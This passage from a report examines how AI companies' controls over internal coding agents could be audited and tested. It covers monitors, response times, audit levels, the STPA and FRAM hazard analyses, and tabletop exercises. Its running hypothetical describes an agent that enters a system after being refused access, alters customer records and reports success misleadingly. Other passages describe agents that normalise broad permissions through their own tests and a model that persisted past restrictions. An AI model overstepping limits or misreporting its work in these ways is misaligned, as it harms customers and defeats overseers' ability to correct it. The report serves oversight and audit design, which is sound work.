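*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to three documents about AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ICO's toolkit on AI and data protection, and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment list from the European Commission's expert group. Five researchers read the documents line by line, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of the results. The study reports 136 security concerns. The NIST framework supposedly leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75% and the ICO toolkit 80%.

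Madhavan and colleagues count a concern as "unaddressed" if they rated it high or extremely high risk, then divide the number of unaddressed concerns by the total they found in the same document. The 80% figure is therefore the share of their own criticisms of the toolkit that they considered serious. A reader would wrongly take it to mean that the toolkit deals with one risk in five. Under this formula, a document with one serious flaw and no others would score 100%, while a document with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50%.

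The published percentages also do not match the published counts:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Reported as "unaddressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

(One table in the study swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, but the text and a later comparison list 78 concerns for NIST.) On these counts, the three documents are almost indistinguishable, and the ICO toolkit no longer appears to come last. The abstract of the July 2025 revision repeats the original figures for NIST and the ICO. In slides from the same month, Madhavan and colleagues said that 60 to 80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities remain unaddressed, which the study did not measure.

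Two other metrics have similar problems. The "root cause" score for a category of concerns is that category's share of the document's total risk. The shares add up to one, so their average depends only on the number of categories. NIST and the ICO toolkit have four categories and an average of 0.25, while ALTAI has three and an average of 0.33. Madhavan and colleagues interpret ALTAI's higher average as a sign of concentrated weakness, but any document with three categories would have the same average.

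The index of exposure to attack multiplies each category's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. It rises when concerns cluster in one category, whether or not those concerns are dangerous. ALTAI has the highest value, 0.51, mainly because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes.

The individual observations are more convincing than the statistics. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to regular tracking without specifying a frequency. A company could adopt such wording for its coding agent and satisfy it with almost any practice. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the three documents were written for broader purposes than security, but they object to organisations using them as security guides. This objection is fair and does not depend on the percentages.

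### The case for checklists

Checklists are popular partly because nobody has a direct way to measure security. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, describes how software security began with testing programs from the outside, then moved to examining their code, and over 30 years arrived at standards for how they are built. A standard lists known mistakes to avoid, and most organisations have made some of them.

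There is also evidence that basic lists work. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. An organisation can certify by completing a questionnaire that an outside body reviews, or seek the "Plus" version, in which an assessor tests its systems. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet, and found that the scheme's controls would fully or partly mitigate nearly all of them for small companies. The UK government also reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

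The insurance figure probably overstates the effect, since organisations that seek certification are likely to be more careful in other ways. The Lancaster study avoids that problem by comparing controls with specific vulnerabilities, but its result holds only if the controls work as intended. Together they are good evidence that a short list of well-chosen controls prevents many common attacks, though neither shows how many.

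The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, mapped the safeguards it recommends to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' tactics on which Google DeepMind modelled its own taxonomy. In the 2021 version, CIS concluded that its most basic set of safeguards would defend against roughly three-quarters of the techniques used in five common types of attack. This analysis was done on paper and assumes the safeguards are properly implemented, so it is evidence about their design. The mapping is still a better basis for a checklist than a committee's opinion, because a sceptic can look up any technique and see which safeguard is supposed to stop it.

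How much of this benefit carries over to the coding agent depends on the control. Cyber Essentials mainly defends against outsiders with widely available tools. The agent is already behind the firewall, and malware protection has little to detect when the agent uses software the company gave it. Secure settings and access limits help more. If the company has removed unnecessary accounts and administrator rights, a malicious or overeager agent that is refused access has fewer other ways into the system. Installing software updates promptly helps for the same reason.

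CIS included insider misuse of privileges among its five types of attack. However, ATT&CK records what human attackers have done, and a person who misuses access usually has a stable role that colleagues can compare their behaviour with. An agent whose permissions change with each task has no such role. Basic controls can restrict what the agent can reach, but they are much less useful for recognising misuse of its legitimate access, which is the job of the monitor and the reviewer.

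A company should therefore have the basic controls, and an auditor can check them quickly, but passing the audit doesn't show whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent.

### Lessons from other regulated industries

If checklists are useful but limited, much depends on who checks and how. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed American compliance regimes in seven areas, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, to find ways to make AI developers protect their systems against theft, misuse and compromise. Verifying a company's promises about misbehaving agents is much the same problem, though the study was not about them.

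The clearest finding from security audits is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. In the early years of the American health-privacy law HIPAA, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Department of Defense contractors also attested to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 the department audited a sample of them and found missing multifactor authentication and poor management of known vulnerabilities. It now requires many contractors to undergo independent assessments. These were ordinary controls the contractors had agreed to, so there is little reason to accept an AI company's statement that its monitor covers every internal agent without checking.

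Independent checks can also be weak. The number of staff investigating HIPAA cases fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. In the payment-card industry, evaluators found that some approved tools for scanning companies' networks did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Anyone who relies on a test of a control needs to know how well the test works. An auditor learns very little by staging an unauthorised entry that any monitor would catch.

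Mitch and colleagues also compare prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. Prescriptive requirements specify the measure, such as a particular form of encryption. They are easy to understand and check, but they can encourage companies to complete the list without thinking about security as a whole. Outcome-based requirements specify the result and let the company choose how to achieve it. They suit a varied group of organisations, but somebody has to judge whether each company's approach is good enough, which takes time and expertise.

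A framework for controlling a misbehaving agent can combine prescriptive requirements, such as "The company has a monitor", with required outcomes, such as "The company suspends an agent within ten minutes of a confirmed flag". Any auditor can check whether the monitor exists, and can use records or a drill to check the suspension time. The outcome requirement is harder to satisfy on paper alone. It will also become outdated more slowly, because it does not depend on a particular type of monitor. This matters because guidance can go years without revision. The US government, for example, had not updated the cybersecurity section of its security guidance for chemical facilities for more than a decade.

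The RAND study does not establish which regime produced the best security, because too little data on companies' security performance is public. Its recommendations rest on case studies and 17 interviews, relatively few of them with current employees of AI laboratories. Mitch and colleagues propose three possible regimes for AI. Only the strictest, which a government body would enforce, includes independent government penetration tests. The other two rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits, so an agent's monitor would go untested unless the auditors chose to test it.

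### What AI laws make auditors check

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on publication and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law prohibits materially false statements about whether the company follows its framework, but it does not require an outside auditor to check compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication requirements and a 72-hour reporting deadline.

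Incident reports are evidence about performance, but under either law a company can report only the incidents that it notices.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How useful these audits will be for controlling agents depends on the standard the auditors use. If they check a company against its own framework, one that promised to review internal agents "where appropriate" will pass more easily than one that promised to review every flag within an hour, even if the second company controls its agents better. A company could also replace its models, its monitor and the staff who respond to alerts in the year between audits.

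The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to testing performance. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. They also commit, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. But a model evaluation may leave out the permissions, monitor and reviewers the company uses to control the model.

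No law can specify a good audit if nobody has agreed on how to conduct one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, identifies this as a gap: standards have multiplied, but regulators still lack practical ways to verify that companies comply with them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels the auditors stay longer, see more and take less on trust:

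| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangerous capabilities and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
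| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits. However, they also propose a body to audit the auditors, which would constrain that market.

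At the company with the coding agent, a level 1 auditor would largely accept the company's description of its controls, so a monitor that never receives the relevant logs could pass. A level 2 auditor would read escalation logs and interview staff, and could discover that reviewers had been closing flags without opening them. But the auditor would still assume that the areas examined were typical of the rest, and might never look at the system the agent entered. A level 3 auditor can examine any system and monitors continuously, and a certificate becomes invalid when something important changes. This would have covered the two months between Target's certification and its breach.

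The levels indicate how confident the auditor is in a finding, but the auditor still has to choose what to test. An audit could establish to a very high standard that the company's reviewers examine every flag on time, without measuring how often the monitor misses behavior it should flag.

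## Following a misbehaving agent through the framework on paper

A reader can test part of a framework using only its published text. The reader imagines one agent doing one harmful thing, follows it step by step, and checks which promised control should act at each step and whether it could act in time. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have used more elaborate versions of this exercise, called hazard analysis, for decades. The paper exercise tests only the design, so it can show that a control would act too late even if it worked perfectly, but not that the control exists or works.

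### How to trace an agent

The first step is to define the unacceptable outcome precisely. "Loss of control" is too vague, because no reader could say when it had happened. For the coding agent, the outcome might be that it alters customer records in a system that had denied it access, and the wrong records reach customers an hour later. This gives the trace an end point and a deadline.

Next, list the agent's steps in order, with a time for each. For each step, look in the framework for:

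- the control that the company promises;
- its owner, meaning the role or team that operates it;
- the signal that the control needs before it can act;
- the action that it permits;
- the time allowed;
- the evidence that it exists, such as a published measurement or an outside test.

If the framework has no answer, the entry is "not stated". Filling the gap with whatever a sensible company would do tests the reader's assumptions instead of the framework.

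Suppose the company with the coding agent states that its monitor reports 30 minutes after a session ends. The agent completes the harmful change 10 minutes after entering the system, and the session ends immediately.

| Agent's step | Promised control | Owner | Signal needed | Action permitted | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests access, and the system refuses (before minute 0) | Logging | Not stated | The refusal | Record it | Not stated | Promise only |
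| Enters anyway (minute 0) | Approval for high-risk actions | Not stated | A rule that classes this entry as high-risk | Make the agent wait | Before the entry | Promise only; "high-risk" undefined |
| Alters the records (minutes 0 to 10) | Shutdown | "The company" | News of the change while it is happening | Stop the agent | Not stated; useful only before minute 10 | Promise only |
| Reports success and ends the session (minute 10) | Monitor | Not stated | Logs from the agent and from the system it entered | Flag the session | Report at minute 40 | A stated delay, with no measurements |
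| None; the wrong records remain (from minute 40) | Human review | "A human reviewer" | The monitor's flag | Examine the flag | Not stated | Promise only |

The table includes all five of the company's promises, so the company would pass a checklist review. But only approval and shutdown could prevent the change, and neither is likely to. Approval depends on whether somebody classed the entry as high-risk. Shutdown depends on somebody knowing there is a problem, and nobody does until minute 40. By then the change has been complete for half an hour and no session is left to stop.

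The reviewer then has 20 minutes before the records reach customers. That might be enough time to restore them, but the company has not promised any way to do so or named anyone who could. A reader checking the promises one at a time could easily miss this gap, because none of them covers restoring records.

These timings are also the best case. If the agent works on other things for three hours after altering the records, the monitor reports three and a half hours after the change. A 30-minute delay after the agent finishes is realistic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion.

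The table also shows three possible fixes. The company could class any entry after a refusal as high-risk and block it, which would end the trace at minute 0. It could hold changes to customer records until the monitor has reported and a reviewer has dealt with any flag. Or it could keep the current timings and promise a tested way to restore the records within 20 minutes. Readers can't tell which fix is cheapest, but they can ask the company which it has chosen.

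### The response row in three real documents

Real frameworks differ most in the entries for owner and time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and EU law, assigns unnamed "response teams" to investigate incidents and contain them if necessary. It sets no deadline for containment, although it refers to an internal response plan that may have one.

OpenAI's blog post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is much more specific. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

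The full text of Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) makes a "control team" responsible for designing, implementing and stress-testing the measures. At R1, the lowest of its three response levels, it suggests investigating flags within a week at first and within 24 hours as the potential for harm grows. Over the same period, the monitor's coverage should rise from a small sample of agent activity to about 99%.

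| Document | Who responds | What starts the clock | What stops it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | "Response teams" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, August 2026 post | Safety, security and research teams | Monitoring surfaces the activity | A pause, unless the teams clear the alert | Up to 30 minutes to alert, then 30 to decide |
| Phuong and colleagues, level R1 | Control team | The monitor flags the behaviour | Someone investigates | One week, falling to 24 hours |

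None of these would reliably stop a change that takes 10 minutes. OpenAI's could come close if the monitor flagged the activity immediately and the teams decided quickly, but a pause an hour later would still meet the stated times. According to the post, the new monitoring was mandatory in August only for training runs and evaluations that involved tools, for models above a certain capability, and for all tool use by one especially capable model, Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run that used tools.

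Google DeepMind counts response time only until someone investigates, so the company could meet the 24-hour target while the wrong records were still in place. It also doesn't count the time between the agent's action and the flag. Phuong and colleagues accept this delay because R1 is for models that can do only minor, reversible damage. At R2, they call for automatic intervention on more than 99% of agent activity.

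### A generic AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough exercise of this kind so far in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Californian and EU law, to describe a generic, fictional AI developer that uses a coding agent internally.

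They gave the company several safeguards. It protects its model weights, monitors its agents, requires human review before agent-written code joins the shared codebase, restricts what at least some agents can do, and has a process for handling incidents. They asked whether serious risks would remain with all of this in place.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. This definition suits a trace because it includes a deadline and does not require a hostile agent. They listed six losses the company would find unacceptable, and concentrated on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. Then they applied three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering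 that studies accidents caused by interactions between the parts of a system.

### STECA and the missing owners

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system. The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document describing who controls what and how they learn what is happening. For each control, the analyst looks for a complete loop of a controller, an action, the process it acts on, and feedback to the controller. The analyst also checks whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate.

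AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships and marked each element as explicit, implied or absent. If the sources gave no indication of who governed a control, they marked that element absent. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, with each unknown becoming a specific request for disclosure.

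The first pass produced about 50 completeness and consistency items. Public sources were fairly detailed about monitoring, access limits and code review, where most of the items concerned whether a stated figure was good enough. One was whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast an agent acts. The sources were much thinner on who sets policy and who coordinates. Four control actions had no named executor:

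- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries required by California's SB 53;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The sources also do not identify who writes the rules for the automatic controls they describe, or who checks how those rules have changed over time. These controls are access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes (restricted environments in which an agent runs). The refusal at the start of the coding agent's trace could therefore depend on a rule that any of several teams can relax.

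Carlucci and colleagues also found that the executive-level safety officer can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they found no one named who can reduce it. Their own table complicates this claim, since it also gives that officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making scaling decisions. The evidence better supports a narrower finding, that the sources do not name anyone to pause or restrict a model already in use when something goes wrong. That is still a serious omission, because the company would need someone with that authority if it found that many of its coding agents were entering systems after a refusal.

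### STPA and the late shutdown

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to whom and what feedback they receive.
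3. For each order, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find the scenarios that could lead to the unsafe order, or to a correct order having no effect.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a controller can go wrong. It may fail to give a necessary order, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. A company could fail to shut down the coding agent, shut down a well-behaved one, or shut down the right one after the damage is done. If it suspends the agent instead, it could lift the suspension before finding out what happened.

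In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius had already used STPA to study how an AI agent inside a company could steal sensitive code. The analysis was meant to find causes of harm that a company could use to check its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself, which controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. One of the unsafe orders they identified is a shutdown that the safety team gives after the agent has already produced harmful output. They trace it to four general causes:

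- The team recognises the problem, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.
- The warning exists but reaches the team late.
- The warning is buried among routine data.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.

In all four, the team is right to order the shutdown and the agent may stop immediately. An inspector who tested the shutdown mechanism would find nothing wrong with it. The fault is in the timing of the whole arrangement. Carlucci and colleagues therefore conclude that oversight must be able to detect and intervene faster than the agent can take any action that matters for safety. If it can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up.

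In the trace above, a 30-minute hold on the change would be too short, because the report would arrive just as the hold expired. The hold would also have to cover the time a reviewer needs to read the report and decide. If that takes 15 minutes, the hold has to last at least 45. Many users would find that delay intolerable for every line of code, so the company would have to choose which changes are dangerous enough to hold.

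For the full analysis, a language model generated about 250 scenarios, a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types, and people checked the output. In several types, a shutdown fails for ordinary technical reasons, such as an order sent to the wrong agent. The scenarios are useful for a drill, though Carlucci and colleagues warn that the language model may have influenced which ones they considered.

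### FRAM and the decay of controls

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with systems that deteriorate while everyone does an acceptable job. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as writing code or reviewing it, and records how the output of each one affects the others. Output varies even in normal work, since a developer's instructions may be detailed or brief and a review may be careful or quick. The analyst looks for ways these normal variations could combine to produce a bad result, an effect called functional resonance.

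Carlucci and colleagues used six functions: directing the agent, generating code, integrating the code, monitoring the agent, providing infrastructure and setting policy. Integration is the vulnerable point, because a single decision to accept or reject a change depends on the developer, the agent, the monitor and the company's rules. The monitor may contribute nothing to that decision, because it examines sessions after they end and its result can arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change.

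They derived four patterns of decay. The first is correlated drift, in which the company relaxes several controls for the same reason. Suppose it gives the coding agent temporary access to a billing system to meet a deadline, and nobody removes it. Later it retires a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. Meanwhile the number of agent-written changes doubles, but the company still has two reviewers. Each decision is defensible, and the company still has three layers of control on paper. But the agent can now do more damage, the monitor is less likely to detect it, and each change gets half as much of a reviewer's time. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk that operators may oversee agents less rigorously over time, which could make a model more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change.

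Changing the model can do the same damage overnight, because the company tuned its monitor and review rules to the old model's habits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case from that year, involving a model built to work for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. The existing evaluations had missed these failures, which OpenAI noticed during limited, monitored use. It paused access and added evaluations and whole-session monitoring before restoring access. This is good evidence that a new model can make existing controls inadequate, and that a cautious introduction can reveal the problem early.

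In the third pattern, which Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation, the agent's own code gradually becomes the standard by which the company judges its work. Suppose the coding agent tends to give programs broader permissions than they need. It writes one such program and a test that treats the broad permissions as correct, and a reviewer accepts both. The next time, the agent uses that code as an example, and the reviewer sees a familiar design that passes its test. After a year, a program with only the permissions it needs might look wrong to reviewers.

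The last pattern arises because the agent explains its own work. A reviewer who reads that the agent "removed a redundant check" looks for confirmation that the check was redundant instead of asking what it was for. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review and argue that it affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. The agent may have misjudged the check rather than lied about it. A company could measure the effect by giving some reviewers the code without the explanation and comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

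These four patterns are predictions. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. To their credit, they also report two patterns they dropped. One was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, and the other amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

### How far to trust a paper analysis

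Different analysts will get different results, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They offer their findings as one defensible application of each method. For example, one of the eight hazards in their tables is that the agent works faster than the company can detect and intervene. That sounds like a description of the late shutdown, but they link the late shutdown to three other hazards and not to that one. Another team might well have linked it to the speed hazard instead, and given speed more prominence.

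This is a reason to have two people fill in the trace table separately. Where they disagree about who owns a control, the framework is probably ambiguous. People who know the system can also help. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers asked participants to map the control structure and later used their contributions in a full STPA.

As with the scorecards, a document that doesn't name an owner for a control is only weak evidence that the company has none, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that companies lack these owners. OpenAI's August post, for instance, names teams that its governance framework leaves out. But a company that has an owner for each control can easily say so, and if it still doesn't after someone asks, the omission is more worrying.

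The lack of rankings is a greater practical difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues did not estimate severity or likelihood because they had no data on how often incidents occur, how much activity the monitors examine or how many changes reviewers handle. That was honest and better than inventing numbers, but it leaves a company with about 50 items and no indication of where to start. Tracing from a specific outcome partly solves this. In the coding example, the lack of a way to restore the records is urgent because every other control comes too late or depends on an undefined term. A reader can establish that without any probabilities.

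FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately worked against its controls would violate this assumption, and the four patterns would then understate the danger. Shah and Flynn reported that most events flagged by Google DeepMind's prototype monitor did not stem from adversarial intent, so the assumption fits many ordinary cases. The Roadmap cautiously starts from the opposite assumption, and Phuong and colleagues even assume that untrusted agents coordinate with one another, which is more than they expect.

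A reader can run the trace twice, because neither assumption covers everything. In the first run, the agent is overeager and doesn't try to hide. In the second, the reader crosses out every control that depends on the agent's honesty, such as its own report of what it did. This changes little on paper in the coding example, because the agent's report was already misleading and the controls were already late. The second run would matter more if the company fixed the controls to act in time.

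### The case against fault trees and probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues considered several better-known methods before choosing these three. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Event tree analysis runs forwards from a triggering event, and a bow-tie diagram combines the two. Carlucci and colleagues objected that analysts using these methods look for failed parts, whereas an accident may come from parts that work but interact badly. They also objected that gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger.

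The second objection is persuasive for drift. An event tree has to start from a specific event, and no single event marks when the reviewers became too busy.

The first is less convincing. An analyst could draw a fault tree for the coding agent in which wrong records reach customers if nothing blocks the entry *and* nobody restores the records in time. The causes under the second condition would be "the monitor misses the entry", "the alert arrives late" and "the reviewer dismisses the flag". A late alert fits in the tree even though nothing has broken. STPA requires the analyst to consider lateness for every order, while someone drawing a fault tree has to think of it unprompted. This makes STPA better for finding hazards, but fault trees are still useful for organising them afterwards. The trace table resembles an event tree, and it works because the agent's entry is a clear trigger.

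There is also little direct evidence about which method finds more hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an earlier study that Fillingham also worked on, cites evidence from outside AI that STPA can find hazards that other common methods miss, but it does not compare its framework with one built on a different method. Carlucci and colleagues compare their approach mainly with tests of the model alone, which are unlikely to reveal a missing owner or an overworked reviewer. A fairer comparison would have two teams analyze the same company, one using STPA and the other using fault trees.

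They rejected quantitative models for three reasons. Nobody had an established way to break loss of control into steps that could each be given a probability, there was no record of catastrophic cases from which to estimate frequencies, and tests of a model's propensity to misbehave were too immature to supply reliable inputs. These reasons are convincing for the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, but it also calls most of its risk tiers for that category exploratory, and a company's willingness to produce an estimate is little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

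The reasons for leaving out numbers are weaker for more ordinary failures. A company can count how often an alert arrives after the harmful change without waiting for a catastrophe. The Roadmap's taxonomy of attack steps also weakens the first reason, but Phuong and colleagues based their additions to MITRE ATT&CK on theory and warn that these could be wrong or incomplete. The taxonomy is therefore a starting point for quantitative work and not yet a sound basis for estimates. An outsider was right to leave the numbers out in 2026, but a company with its own records has less excuse for doing so.

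### Disclosure in two tiers

To find out whether controls are decaying, somebody needs figures from more than one date. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies periodically report:

- the monitor's coverage;
- the time from an alert to an intervention;
- the number of agent-written changes relative to the reviewers' capacity;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
- the number and age of exceptions to access limits and sandboxes.

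Current AI regulation does not generally require such figures. A detailed list of exceptions would also show an attacker, or an agent, where the controls are weakest, which is a good reason not to publish all of the figures. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose giving the public aggregated or redacted indicators in safety reports, and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted outside firm.

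For the coding agent, the public report might give 98% coverage and a typical time of 45 minutes from alert to intervention, while the auditor would learn which systems made up the other 2%. Summary figures like these can hide the failure that a trace is meant to find. If the billing system is in the missing 2%, the agent could enter it with no chance of being flagged, and a few alerts could have waited for days even if the typical time was 45 minutes. A useful public tier would therefore also include the slowest response times and report coverage separately for the most sensitive systems, without naming them.

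The proposal also depends on an auditor with a reliable method, which the field still lacks. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs. Some of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits, although the ranking came from the wider group. In the meantime, a company could start collecting the figures itself. A single report of 98% coverage has limited value, but if coverage was 99.5% six months earlier and access exceptions have tripled since, the company has a reason to investigate before an agent misbehaves.

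## Rehearsing an incident in a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would be on duty during a real incident talk through a simulated one together, without touching any real systems. This tests an assumption made when tracing an incident on paper, that "a human reviewer" will receive a flag and then do the right thing. The exercise takes a few hours. It can reveal that the reviewer expects the security team to suspend the agent while the security team expects the reviewer to do it, a problem that someone reading the framework or auditing it would not easily discover.

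### How an exercise runs

NIST's guidance on tabletop exercises is 20 years old, but later US government manuals follow much the same outline. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises from tests. A test checks whether a system works, for example by cutting its power or timing how quickly a chain of emergency phone calls reaches everyone. An exercise checks whether a plan works by having the people with roles in it respond to a simulated emergency. In a tabletop exercise they only discuss what they would do, whereas in a functional exercise they carry out their duties in a simulated environment.

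The organisers first set objectives, such as checking that the plan assigns the right roles and that those roles fit together. They then invite the people with responsibilities under the plan. Grance and colleagues recommend separate sessions for senior managers and operational staff before a combined one, because the two groups make different decisions. A session lasts two to eight hours and takes at least a month to plan.

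A facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions about it. The scenario should be short, because players tend to pick a long one apart instead of responding to it. Players receive new information as the exercise goes on. In the *Situation Manual* (2020), a template from the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, each part of the exercise opens with an update on events, which the players then discuss in groups. Some exercises also use "injects", which are messages the organisers write in advance, each with a set time, sender and recipient. Grance and colleagues describe injects for functional exercises, but they work just as well in tabletop exercises. One of their examples is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late.

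Evaluators take notes and stay out of the discussion. Under the *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), they record who made each decision, what prompted it and how the group reached it. Observers do not take part directly but may ask questions or offer expertise, according to CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024).

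Immediately after the exercise, the players discuss what went well and badly. The evaluators then compare the discussion with the written plan, explain any deviations and write an after-action report. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, pairs this report with an improvement plan. In CISA's version of the improvement plan, each corrective action has a deadline and someone responsible.

### Authority, conflicting duties and time

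For the company with the coding agent, an exercise answers some of the five test questions much better than others. It best shows whether anyone has the authority to act. When the facilitator asks who will suspend the agent, the players have to name someone, and an evaluator can check that name against the framework. The exercise also shows how a flag moves up the company, since each player has to say whom they would tell and what they would wait for.

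The exercise also reveals conflicting duties. An engineer may be responsible both for keeping the billing system running and for shutting out an agent that has entered it, and the framework may not specify which duty comes first. Players may also disagree about whether a control applies. If only one of two experienced engineers thinks "high-risk actions" covers the agent's entry, the wording needs to be clearer.

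A tabletop exercise cannot show whether the monitor would flag the entry. When the facilitator announces a flag, they are assuming that the monitor works. The exercise also doesn't show whether a player who promises to suspend the agent has the login to do it. Answering those questions requires live tests and shutdown drills on real systems.

Decision time is harder to classify. Ordinary tabletop exercises measure it badly because the organisers fit the incident into less time than it would really take. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exercise of a few hours can cover an incident lasting weeks. But if the players get as many minutes for each decision as they would in a real incident, the exercise gives a rough idea of how long they need. A group that takes 25 minutes to agree in a meeting room will probably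 take at least that long in a real incident when half of them are at home.

If even a good team can't respond before the harm is done, more training will not help much. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that an organisation prepares in advance, like the rules that halt stock market trading. For an AI that deliberately undermines human control, the paper recommends a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise.

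That analysis concerns catastrophes, and the people responding to the coding agent would probably not know within 20 minutes whether it had acted deliberately. Automatically suspending an agent that enters a system after a refusal would make sense in either case, provided someone could quickly lift a mistaken suspension.

### The AI exercises so far

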